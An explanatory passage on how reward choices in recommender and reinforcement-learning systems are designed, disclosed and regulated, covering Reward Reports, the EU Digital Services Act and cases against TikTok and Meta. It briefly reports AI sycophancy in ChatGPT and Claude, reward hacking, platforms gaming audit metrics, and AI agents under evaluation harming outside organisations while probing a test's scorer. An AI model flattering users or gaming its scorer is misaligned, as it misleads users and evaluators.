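When no outside norm settles a question, economists ask who has the authority to decide, and it is usually the owner. According to the theory of incomplete contracts, the two parties to a contract earn the most together when the owner is the party whose decisions on matters the contract leaves open affect profit most. That may be a good reason for a company to own its feed. But this result covers only the two parties' profit, so it doesn't show that the company's decisions will suit anyone else.

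### Value choices in stating the problem

Many of these decisions look technical. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, find value choices in every step of setting up an optimisation problem. Someone has to choose the objective, the options the system can pick from, the constraints it must respect and how to measure each quantity.

One of their examples is city transport. A private operator might maximise profit while meeting a minimum level of service to poorer districts, whereas a public agency might maximise access within a budget. Both care about access and money, but the results can differ greatly. Suppose an operator runs 100 bus trips a day, losing £50 on each trip to a poor district and making £100 on each trip elsewhere. If the contract requires 10 trips to the poor district, a profit-maximising company will run exactly 10. An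 agency that maximises trips there and only has to break even will run 66.

The company does the minimum because a constraint gives it no reason to do more. The agency's objective also has a drawback, since it leaves the rest of the city with 34 trips. Turning a value into the objective is not always better. Laufer and colleagues point out that a car maximising only safety would never leave its parking space.

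The list of options also contains assumptions about power. A model that calculates the best fine for an offence treats the amount as one person's choice, although fines come out of a long public process. Laufer and colleagues also imagine a company board deciding how to use the company's earnings. The board might put dividends first, but it might spend more on pay if it included union representatives.

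Outsiders can't always tell whether an omission was deliberate. A shirt company that minimises the cost of cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions, and its formula looks the same whether or not its managers knew about the danger. As with Korinek and Balwit's Mark, outsiders need evidence beyond the formula to judge the company.

Hildebrandt argues that the things that matter to people are not computable, but that people can make them computable in different ways, and which way they choose matters. A company could measure friendship by messages sent, hours spent together or survey answers, and feeds trained on these measures would each promote different behaviour.

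Gilbert likewise rejects the idea that a definition of the good already exists for engineers to encode. He points out that nobody was a jaywalker until cars changed how roads worked. A new technology can therefore change the activity that people would use to judge it. These arguments are good reasons to keep a reward open to revision, but they don't help much in choosing between two rewards today. Hildebrandt argues that law should limit which goals and rewards are allowed without choosing the goal itself.

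### How far a platform can move people

The choice of reward matters more when a platform can change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this ability:

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over participants u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

Here z(u) is what participant u does now, and z_f(u) is what that participant would do if the company took action f, such as changing its ranking. E averages over chance. Suppose two viewers each watch 10 minutes of news a day, and a new ranking would move one to 16 minutes and the other to 6. The average distance is (6 + 4) ÷ 2 = 5 minutes, although average viewing rises by only 1 minute. If no other action the company could take would produce a larger average distance, its performative power is 5 minutes.

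A company with a lot of performative power can gain by steering people toward behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable, while a company with none can only predict people as they are. Hardt and colleagues prove that the extra gain from steering can't exceed a fixed multiple of the company's performative power.

They also show how alternatives limit that power, in a model where people change themselves to earn a good rating from an algorithm:

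P ≤ 2 × L × (value of the service − value of the best alternative)

L converts the cost of changing into the units used to measure the change. Suppose a good rating on a video platform is worth 10 to a video maker who could earn 7 elsewhere. She will spend at most 3 on changing her videos to suit the algorithm. If L is 1, the bound is 6, because she may already have moved 3 in one direction and could instead move 3 in the opposite direction. If she could earn 10 elsewhere, the platform couldn't get her to change her videos at all. A company can reach the bound more easily if it can tailor its decisions to each person.

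*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this kind of power in web search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and the study collected about 57,000 searches over five months. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result lost 42% of its clicks on average. When it moved down two places, it lost more than half. The loss reached 66% when the extension both moved the result down and added advertisements or shopping boxes.

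The experiment is relevant to a legal dispute. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this research, estimates how much of a rival's traffic Google could influence. It assumes that 80% of the rival's visits from search come through Google, that the rival is in the top two results for 70% of those, and that the effect is a fifth smaller than the 66% measured for the top result. The result is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%. This is an illustration, since only the 66% comes from the experiment and the other figures are assumptions.

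The figures measure clicks, not harm. People may click the top result because Google usually puts a good one there, and they might stop trusting it if the results stayed bad for months. The experiment can't show how soon that would happen, but a comparison site that loses a third of its visitors may go out of business before Google's users notice anything wrong.

*Lecture I* (2024), a philosophical treatment of power online, contrasts platforms with social patterns that emerge from many people's uncoordinated choices. A platform is a single actor that can change conditions for a whole population in a fairly controlled way, so it is at least clear whom to ask for a change.

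### When leaving corrects the reward

Economic theory partly supports the market reply. If people can trade everything they value, including effects on third parties, and no company has market power, trade leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* notes that even this ideal gives more weight to people who start with more resources.

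Hardt and colleagues find a similar result with just two companies. If the companies offer perfect substitutes and people always pick the better deal, each has to demand as little adaptation as it can without losing money, and performative power falls to zero. But a company without the power to change people can still misjudge what they want. For example, two identical video apps might both rank videos by viewing time and keep people up too late.

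Companies sometimes correct a reward because it harms them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, after loud complaints. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it probably hurt the company with customers, advertisers, investors and employees, because it offended widely shared values. In both cases the fault was easy to see, and the people who saw it could cause trouble for the company.

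People may keep using an app they would prefer didn't exist, because quitting alone would leave them worse off. Suppose each student at a college would score 0 if nobody used the app and −2 if everyone did, but a student who quit alone would be left out and score −7. Each student gains 5 by staying, which a standard measure would count as a benefit from the app, even though all of them would be better off without it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found this pattern in experiments with college students who had real money at stake. TikTok and Instagram appeared to benefit students by the standard measure but made them worse off once the researchers counted the costs to non-users. This is strong evidence that continued use doesn't prove a benefit, at least among students. It doesn't show that a different reward would solve the problem,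 because a feed trained on a better reward could also leave non-users out.

Users also can't punish a harm they don't notice. *Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents will free users from platforms or lock them in, cites an audit by Dash and colleagues that found Amazon's recommendations favoured its own brands over comparable products. A shopper can't compare Amazon's list with the one a neutral ranker would have produced. Competition can even make such harms worse. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering chatbot, so a rival that offered franker advice might lose customers.

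Some of the people harmed aren't users. If a chatbot advises someone against apologising to a friend, the friend has no subscription to cancel. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation harmed outside organisations that had no say in the tests. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, linked one such attack mainly to the agents' interest in how the test's scorer worked.

Finally, the users of a free app don't pay for it. Suppose a new reward drives away 2% of users but leads the rest to see enough extra advertisements to raise revenue per user by 3%. Total revenue then rises by about 0.9% (0.98 × 1.03 ≈ 1.009). Companies can also include advertising directly in the objective, as Shopee does in its ranking formula. Users still have some influence, because advertisers won't pay for an app without users, but the company can profit from a change that most of its users dislike.

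### A border-testing system and a toothbrushing app

Governments and clinicians also use reinforcement learning, with rewards unrelated to revenue. When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only some of them for COVID-19. It used a system called Eva to choose whom to test, aiming to find as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, in *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*, describe Eva as the first national-scale system of its kind, working at all 40 points of entry. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that some of Eva's main ideas resemble those advertisers use to place ads on social media.

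Eva grouped travellers by country, region, age and gender, estimated the infection rate in each group, and updated the estimates as test results came in. It also had to use some tests on groups with little data. Suppose Greece has 10,000 tests, and 1% of a well-tested group is infected. In a rarely tested group, the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 1.6%. Testing only the well-tested group finds 100 cases. The alternative is to use the first 1,000 tests on the rarely tested group. If its rate is 1.6%, those tests find 16 cases, and using the other 9,000 on the same group finds another 144, for a total of 160. If its rate is 0%, the other 9,000 go to the well-tested group and find 90. Exploring therefore finds 125 cases on average, 25 more than testing only the well-tested group, even though the rarely tested group has a lower expected infection rate (0.8%).

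Eva ran from 6 August to 1 November. In the peak season it processed nearly 42,000 travellers' forms a day and sent nearly 17% of arriving households for testing, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) reports that Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on countries' published epidemic figures. Because of Eva's data, Greece also began requiring a negative test before travel from some countries earlier than it otherwise would have. Nature Asia reports that this stopped an estimated 6.7% more infected travellers in the peak season.

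These comparisons come from models of what other policies would have achieved, since Greece didn't run the policies side by side. Eva also had an advantage few companies have, in that a test result measures fairly directly what the government wanted to know. Its success therefore doesn't prove that public bodies generally choose better rewards.

Some conflicts of interest remained. Travellers from groups with higher estimated infection rates faced more tests because of their nationality, age or gender, and their inconvenience wasn't included in the goal of finding infections. More personal data might have improved the predictions, but lawyers and privacy experts helped keep the questions to a minimum. Exemplars in Global Health's *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece* quotes Hamsa Bastani, one of the designers, as saying that Eva needed surprisingly little information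 and didn't ask about jobs or itineraries.

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, decides when to send prompts to brush. The team behind it included dental and behavioural scientists. Before the clinical trial began, Trella, Zhang and colleagues published the reward and the reasons for it in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022). In outline, it is

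reward = min(B − P, 180) − C

B is the number of seconds the person brushed, P is the number of seconds they pressed too hard, and C is a penalty for sending too many prompts. If someone brushes for 150 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them, the system's reward is 130 before the penalty. The cap of 180 means that the system gets no extra reward for encouraging people to brush for more than three minutes.

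The penalty addresses a problem that Facebook's notifications also had: a prompt that works tonight may make the person ignore next week's. The learning method was too simple to plan that far ahead, so the designers subtracted an estimate of the later harm from today's reward, using simulations to choose the amount. People may start ignoring prompts if the penalty is too small, or miss helpful ones if it is too large.

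Publishing the formula lets a dentist object that brushing time is only a proxy for healthy teeth, or that the penalty is too low, but it doesn't show that the app works. The 2024 paper on the trial covers how well the algorithm's design held up and includes a plan for a randomised controlled trial the following year.

### When officials choose the metric

Officials can choose bad proxies too. Laufer and colleagues discuss PredPol, a commercial program that used past crime data to recommend where police should patrol. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but last year's records show 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. If every extra patrol goes to the first district, police will record more offences there, and next year's figures will seem to confirm the choice. People in that district can't switch to another police force, so they have even less choice than an app's users.

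Governments also rely on poor data. Knowledge at Wharton notes that border policies commonly use publicly reported infection figures, which missed many travellers without symptoms. Officials may also have their own interests. A government most worried about tourist income could have set Eva to keep queues short.

An official metric can also fail because companies adapt to it. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models an auditor who publishes a method of measuring how much harmful content a platform shows to a protected group, such as children. The platform could lower its score by favouring versions of that content that the audit doesn't detect because their spellings or captions are different, while children see as much harmful material as before.

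Public use of reinforcement learning can also strengthen people who already have power. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that recommends fishing quotas, where the reward is the size of the catch and the state is the number of fish of one species. The system would not account for a seabird that eats the fish, or a village that depends on another species, unless someone added them to the model. The people with the most influence over fishing policy are likely to also have the most say in what gets added.

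Private suppliers may gain influence even if officials keep the final decision. Chapman and colleagues distinguish the power to decide from the power to set the agenda. They discuss a climate model in which the system can choose only among a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and nature protection. A company that supplied such a model would have a financial interest in which options it offered, and a minister might choose freely among them without knowing what the company had left out. If the policy failed, the company could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the software would learn, which might protect it from a negligence claim.

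Most of these environmental uses were still proposals when Chapman and colleagues wrote, so they were warning about what could happen. They recommend consulting the communities that depend on the resource, using open software, documenting how the system was trained, and deciding in advance who is legally responsible. An agency that wrote its own reward but bought the rest of the system from a company would still need all of these protections.

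## Disclosing what a system is optimised for

Anyone who wants to challenge a reward, whether a regulator, a driver or a minister buying software, first has to find out what it is. The four most important facts are which events the company counts, how it weights them, how far ahead the system optimises, and which metric decides whether a new version launches. The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022 would cover all four. Companies already publish some of this information, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

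### Four design choices and their risks

Gilbert and colleagues argue that the main risks of reinforcement learning arise when designers set up the task, and their white paper pairs four design choices with four risks. Someone should therefore examine the designers' choices before the system runs, as well as the system's behaviour afterwards.

How far ahead a system should plan depends on the task. A self-driving car that plans only a moment ahead may slam on its brakes at every stop sign, while one that plans miles ahead may crawl along to save fuel and anger the drivers behind it. A longer horizon also usually needs more information, which creates a risk of inappropriate information flow because people may have given that information for another purpose. For example, a feed that tries to anticipate when someone is about to log off might track how long that person lingers on each post.

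The way a reward is defined carries the risk of reward hacking. Designers can check for problems by removing one term from the reward, retraining the system and seeing what changes, but several workable rewards may pass this test. For example, the designer of a dishwashing robot might be building something like a dishwasher, which needs only a measure of a clean dish and may change how people use the kitchen, or might be teaching the robot to wash up as a child would, in the kitchen as it is. Experiments with the reward can't settle which of these the designer should want.

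Designers also leave out information to make a task easier to learn. Gilbert and colleagues link this to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Suppose self-driving cars at a four-way stop track only the distances between vehicles and ignore pedestrians' gaze and drivers' hand signals. If one company's fleet dominated the streets, the city might redesign its junctions and change what it expects of pedestrians to suit the cars. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a newsletter summary of the white paper, adds that leaving information out can change what a reward means and shift risk onto other systems. Tesla made such a choice when it decided to rely on cameras alone. According to the white paper, it didn't document how the change affected things like the distance its cars keep from the vehicle ahead.

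The fourth choice is to train several systems in one environment, where the risk is Goodhart's law. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in market value. Gilbert and colleagues want designers of such systems to compare them with conventional methods, limit how far losses can spread, and tell regulators which simulations they used. They concede that nobody yet has the theory needed to fully document how learning systems will adapt to each other.

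These pairings are useful prompts for a reviewer, but they are loose. The same white paper's example of celebrity faces on video thumbnails is a case of Goodhart's law with only one recommender.

### Three kinds of feedback and three branches of law

A thermostat illustrates the white paper's three kinds of feedback. It switches the furnace on when the room gets cold, which is control feedback. A smarter thermostat also learns from past results to switch the furnace on earlier, which is behavioural feedback. If thousands of households install one, people may come to expect steadier temperatures and the town's demand for electricity may change. These changes are exogenous feedback, because they happen outside what the thermostat's designer modelled. Gilbert and colleagues match each kind to a branch of US law.

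They match control feedback to antitrust law. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs a business practice's harm to competition against its benefits. A Reward Report that listed the designs a company had considered and rejected would give the court alternatives to compare with the chosen design. A regulator might then treat a citywide fleet of self-driving cars as a common carrier, which must offer everyone fair access, or check that the fleet's sensors don't exclude cyclists.

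Liability law applies to behavioural feedback. Under strict liability, a producer pays for harm even if it was not careless. Under negligence, a claimant usually has to show that the producer could have foreseen and prevented the harm, which is difficult when a system has learned its behaviour after release. Gilbert and colleagues describe Reward Reports as "design receipts" that would make such harms foreseeable by recording the known risks of each design.

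Companies have a reason not to report what their systems are optimised for, because the report could be used against them in court. If a video platform records that optimising over a longer horizon might encourage compulsive viewing, and then does it anyway, it has supplied evidence to anyone who later sues. Companies that report voluntarily therefore have an incentive to be vague. A legal duty to record foreseeable risks would help, since omitting one would then create legal risk too.

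Exogenous feedback falls under administrative law, which governs how public agencies use their powers. Gilbert and colleagues imagine an agency that buys a system to recommend which businesses should close during an epidemic. The officials don't understand the technical choices, and the supplier lacks the expertise to judge how to use the results. A Reward Report would record whether the officials or the supplier made each choice. The legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz have proposed that courts hold such a system to the same constitutional limits as the government. Courts would ask whether the system does a job traditionally done only by government, whether the state compelled or strongly encouraged the supplier's actions, and how closely the supplier is entangled with public officials.

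The white paper assigns no branch of law to inappropriate information flow, although privacy law is an obvious candidate.

### What a Reward Report contains

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a template with six sections.

| Section | What the company records |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and how to contact them |
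| Optimisation intent | The goal, the horizon, the metrics in the reward, other metrics used for tuning or oversight, and known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who else has a stake, what explanations people get, and how they can contest a decision |
| Implementation | How engineers chose and scaled the terms of the reward, how they measure them, and how they collect data and retrain |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and the standards the system must meet |
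| System maintenance | When the company will revisit the document, what events would make it do so sooner, and a log of changes |

Model cards, which describe trained models, and datasheets, which describe datasets, are older documents that cover related ground. Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation* points out that developers complete both when they create the model or data, and the documents then go out of date as the system evolves. The changelog is meant to prevent this. If OpenAI had kept one for ChatGPT, the April 2025 entry would have recorded that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had been added to the reward, and readers could have asked about flattery before users encountered it.

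One of the worked examples shows what an outsider could do with a full set of weights. It describes an imagined deployment of software that smooths traffic at a motorway exit in California by steering the self-driving cars among the other vehicles. With the values given in the example, the reward is

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × (sum of max(1 − hᵢ, 0) over all the self-driving cars)

Here v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between self-driving car i and the vehicle ahead. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one car follows 0.4 seconds behind another vehicle, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.06 = 19.94. If the traffic speeds up to 20.1 and the gap shrinks to almost nothing, the reward rises to 25 − 4.9 − 0.1 = 20.0, because the extra speed adds more reward than the tailgating removes. The reward still discourages crashing, since a crash ends the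 simulation and forfeits all later reward. But a road safety group could read the formula and ask for a weight higher than 0.1 on short gaps.

The example's changelog also records that the designers extended the modelled road from 500 to 800 metres. The system had done worse on the real road than in simulation, and they found that 500 metres was too short for stop-and-go waves to form.

### BlenderBot 3

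The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve through users' feedback. Outside researchers wrote its Reward Report with help from Meta's team, drawing on the company's research paper, blog post, model card and code.

The researchers could describe in detail how users and other models judged BlenderBot 3's conversations. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a list of complaints such as "Rude or Inappropriate". Other models judged whether a message was safe and whether a user was trying to provoke the chatbot. The researchers could also report Meta's tests, in which paid crowdworkers held 15-message conversations. About 46% rated BlenderBot 3 as knowledgeable, compared with 23% for its predecessor.

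This was enough to support some pointed criticism. Users reacted positively to only about 4% of messages and marked about 1% as off topic, so the feedback may have covered only the best and worst replies. Users who found a reply accurate and relevant but off-putting had no better option than "Other Reason". Fifteen messages may also be too few to show how the chatbot behaves in a long conversation.

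The sections on measurement and engineering tricks are blank. Meta hadn't published how often it would retrain the model or what would prompt retraining, and the researchers couldn't establish how it would weigh users' feedback against the labels it had paid for. They were also unsure of the goal. They list thumbs votes as a performance metric in one place, describe the reward as minimising safety risk in another, and suggest three possible aims for the learning process, any of which Meta might put first.

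A Reward Report written with the developer's help established the events, but not the weights, the horizon or the rule for releasing a new version. It records that users seeking recourse could vote a message down or raise the matter on the project's code page. By January 2023, the changelog listed no updates to the chatbot.

No company appears to have adopted the format for its own product. The project website, Reward Reports, offers a template and a guide for contributors but names no company that uses them. The examples for a game-playing program, a film recommender and the traffic system all came from the researchers. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the template, writes on Hugging Face that companies are largely unregulated, "so the burden of documentation falls on the public".

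### Disclosures that already exist

The table compares what the public or, where stated, researchers and regulators can learn from existing disclosures.

| Disclosure | Events | Weights | Horizon | Launch metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | The most significant ones | Reasons for relative importance, no numbers | Not required | Not required |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | On request | On request | On request | On request |
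| China's algorithm filings (public part) | In general terms | No | No | No |
| Twitter's ranking code, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Reactions to one post | No |
| X's ranking code, January 2026 | Yes | No | Reactions to one post | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution | No | No | No | No |

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. A company could comply by explaining that comments count for more than likes because they show stronger interest. That statement is true whether a comment is worth 2 likes or 15, but in the earlier example, the choice between those weights determines whether post A or post B ranks first. Readers therefore couldn't use the statement to predict what the feed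 will show, even though it is accurate.

Article 40 provides for more detailed disclosure, but to fewer people. Regulators can require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommenders. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, the society-wide harms that these platforms must assess. The European Commission's detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and list A/B test results as an example of data that researchers might request. A well-chosen request could reveal a launch metric, which no public disclosure in the table does. But researchers have struggled to get even data that is already public. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get such data, and in December it found that X had unlawfully obstructed them.

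Chinese rules in force since March 2022 require companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator receives a self-assessment and publishes a short description of each algorithm's purpose and workings. Outsiders can't compare the two, because the self-assessment stays with the regulator.

Twitter disclosed the most about its weights. The code it published in spring 2023 gave a like 0.5 points, a reply 13.5, a reply that the author then engaged with 75, and a report −369, so a 0.1% chance that a reader would report a tweet cancelled out a 2.7% chance of a reply. The accompanying notes said that staff had adjusted the weights over time to improve "platform metrics", but didn't name the metrics. When X published the code of a new ranker in January 2026, the code again included a weighted sum of predicted reactions but omitted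 the values of the weights.

Outsiders also can't confirm from published code that a company runs the same code with the same settings. For example, they would need access to the live system to find out why X's ranked feed showed so few news posts in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

### Behaviour documents

Chatbot developers publish a different kind of document, which describes how the model should behave. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024, set three broad objectives: to help developers and users, benefit humanity, and reflect well on OpenAI. It then gave firm rules, such as obeying the law, and defaults that developers or users could often change, such as asking clarifying questions. Sam Altman said it would help people tell when something was "a bug vs. a decision".

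Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomes the document for that reason but says much of the training process stays private. Contracts with data suppliers make it hard to release the human judgments, and OpenAI thinks the benefit to a few researchers doesn't justify the risk of releasing its reward models. One detail of the reward did come out on Twitter. After users complained that ChatGPT was lazy and left placeholders in code, John Schulman, who led this stage of training at OpenAI, replied that the laziness was partly due to a penalty during training for running out of space. The document said the model should be thorough but efficient and respect length limits, so a reader couldn't have learned from it that a penalty was pushing the model toward shorter answers.

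Interconnects also suggests that publishing such a document can reduce a company's legal exposure, because many laws depend on what a company intended. A Reward Report could have the opposite effect, since it would record the harms the company foresaw. This may help explain why developers have published their intentions but not their rewards.

Behaviour documents still give critics a standard to hold companies to. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so the company couldn't defend the flattering GPT-4o update as a matter of taste. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that the gap between rule and behaviour persisted in GPT-5. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic also told the model not to flatter people or encourage unhealthy reliance, but it later reported that Claude was still sycophantic in some conversations. Neither finding shows that the documents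 are insincere, because a developer can sincerely write a rule and train on a reward that only partly enforces it.

### Gaming, secrecy and unread documents

Companies often object that publishing ranking weights would help people game the system, and spammers would certainly like to know which signals a filter uses. But publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's 2018 ranking change even though the weights were secret, because they could see which posts spread. Those with the staff and money to experiment probably learned the rules sooner than a local charity did. A company could publish how it weights comments against likes and show only regulators how it detects fake accounts.

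Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. Under Article 40, a platform can ask a regulator to change a researcher's request that would expose confidential information. But the need for secrecy is easy to overstate, because companies already reveal a lot in engineering papers. Shopee's engineers published the form of their ranking formula, and YouTube's explained how they trained their recommender. Such papers are much more likely to omit the values of weights and the names of launch metrics, which an outsider would most need to judge whose interests the system serves.

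Getting anyone to write and read the documents is harder. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors report about AI systems they sell to public bodies, asked vendors what would make completing a factsheet worthwhile. The interviewers mentioned technical help, payment and a badge based on a score for the factsheet's quality. A badge might well produce more factsheets, but the score would itself be a proxy, and a vendor could raise it by improving the factsheet without improving the system. Buyers could guard against this by testing some of the claims before signing a contract.

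Even an honest developer may not know what a reward model favours. If Meta had published its instruction to annotators to choose the more engaging reply, readers still wouldn't have known that the reward model trained on those choices would overrate the V12 chatbot. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends that developers record every version of the rubrics, prompts, thresholds and rules for combining scores, since all of these are part of the reward. It also recommends testing whether a trained model improves on some measure other than the reward it was trained on, and tracking answers that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. If developers published a sample of these answers, outsiders could see what the reward favours in practice.

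### What disclosure cannot do alone

Disclosure can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. Meta's paper on its AI characters reveals more about a reward than any of the public disclosures in the table, and it includes A/B results for eight releases. But it reports no measure of loneliness, so readers can't learn from it whether the characters made people lonelier.

Knowing the reward also does not give anyone the power to change it. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments could read a full account of TikTok's ranking and still lose out by quitting alone. Gilbert and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They suggest in their template that a company could name a group of affected people with the right to demand an audit, and they hope that public authorities will eventually certify systems before use. BlenderBot's users had no such right, and neither would Ben, the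 invented driver with the low offers. If his company published its reward, he would learn that it gives his pay a weight of zero, but the company would still set that weight.

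## Regulators and courts that challenge the objective

A company that publishes an unpopular reward can keep using it unless someone with legal power intervenes. During 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, told TikTok and Meta that feeds built to hold attention appeared to break the law. In the United States, juries ruled against Meta twice in two days. The American settlements that followed mostly limit when and for how long teenagers can scroll, and the ranking system can still maximise much the same things during the permitted time.

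### How the Digital Services Act reaches a reward

The Act has applied in full since February 2024, and its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) sorts these risks into four groups: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, threats to democracy and public security, and effects on public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The Article doesn't mention addictive design, but a feed that keeps people awake affects their well-being.

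Companies must also consider how the design of their recommenders influences these risks, so they can't blame late-night scrolling on users' habits alone. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include adapting the recommender. A company that rewards viewing time therefore has to find out whether maximising it harms people and, if so, reduce the harm. Unlike Articles 27 and 40, which deal with disclosing how a ranker works, Articles 34 and 35 deal with its effects on people, but they don't tell the company which reward to use instead.

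The Commission first opens formal proceedings, in which it can demand internal documents and data. If it thinks the company has broken the law, it sends preliminary findings. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) sets out the next steps. The company may read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. The company can also offer commitments, which become binding if the Commission accepts them. Otherwise the Commission may issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The company can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

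The maximum fine depends on whether it is based on the turnover of TikTok or of its parent company, ByteDance. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that ByteDance hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. Slovenske novice's *Evropska komisija znova žuga TikToku, naložila bi mu astronomsko globo* uses a turnover of $34.8 billion for TikTok, which makes the maximum about $2 billion.

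### Three findings against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission opened its TikTok case on 19 February 2024 and published its preliminary view of the app's addictive design on 6 February 2026. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not properly assessed the harm that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender could do. The Commission's preliminary view was also that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Ordinary app logs can supply both figures, so TikTok probably wouldn't have needed a new survey to examine them.

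TikTok already offered screen-time tools and parental controls. The Commission thought the tools were too easy to dismiss and the controls required too much time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to change the basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adapting the recommender, and introducing effective breaks, including at night. A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that the company would challenge them by every available means.

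On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. Capital's *Comisia Europeană*, a Romanian account of the finding, says Meta had also failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanç, 2026) reports that the Commission asked Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommenders less engagement-driven. The last request concerns the reward itself, but it doesn't specify how much less engagement-driven the recommenders would need to be.

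Meta's 2025 risk reports don't list physical and mental well-being as a separate risk area because, Meta says, health effects can arise from every risk and already count toward each one's severity. That is a reasonable way to organise a report, but it means nobody has to produce a figure for well-being. Isola found no analysis in the reports dedicated to how engagement-driven features affect mental health.

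The third finding, on 6 November 2026, looked more closely at how a ranker works. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image is shown more and more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains the Commission's objection that the algorithm treats watching and liking as signs of interest, and gives viewing time more weight than a user's express request to see less of something. A person who presses "not interested" but still watches the next such video may therefore keep getting them.

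The Commission asked TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a recommendation signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how the platform was built. TikTok also said that users had direct control over what they saw, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

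TikTok's risk assessment offers limited support for that defence. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 assessment, in which TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure to permitted videos can harm well-being. TikTok rated a broad category of engagement risks as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. One safeguard spreads out similar videos on sensitive themes, but TikTok doesn't say in the assessment how much repetition the system allows. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but removing those videos doesn't prevent a teenager from seeing several permitted videos about despair in a row.

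Tests by Amnesty International indicate that such sequences occur. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, describes accounts set up as children's that went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in less than an hour. Such tests can show what the feed is capable of, but not how many real teenagers have the same experience.

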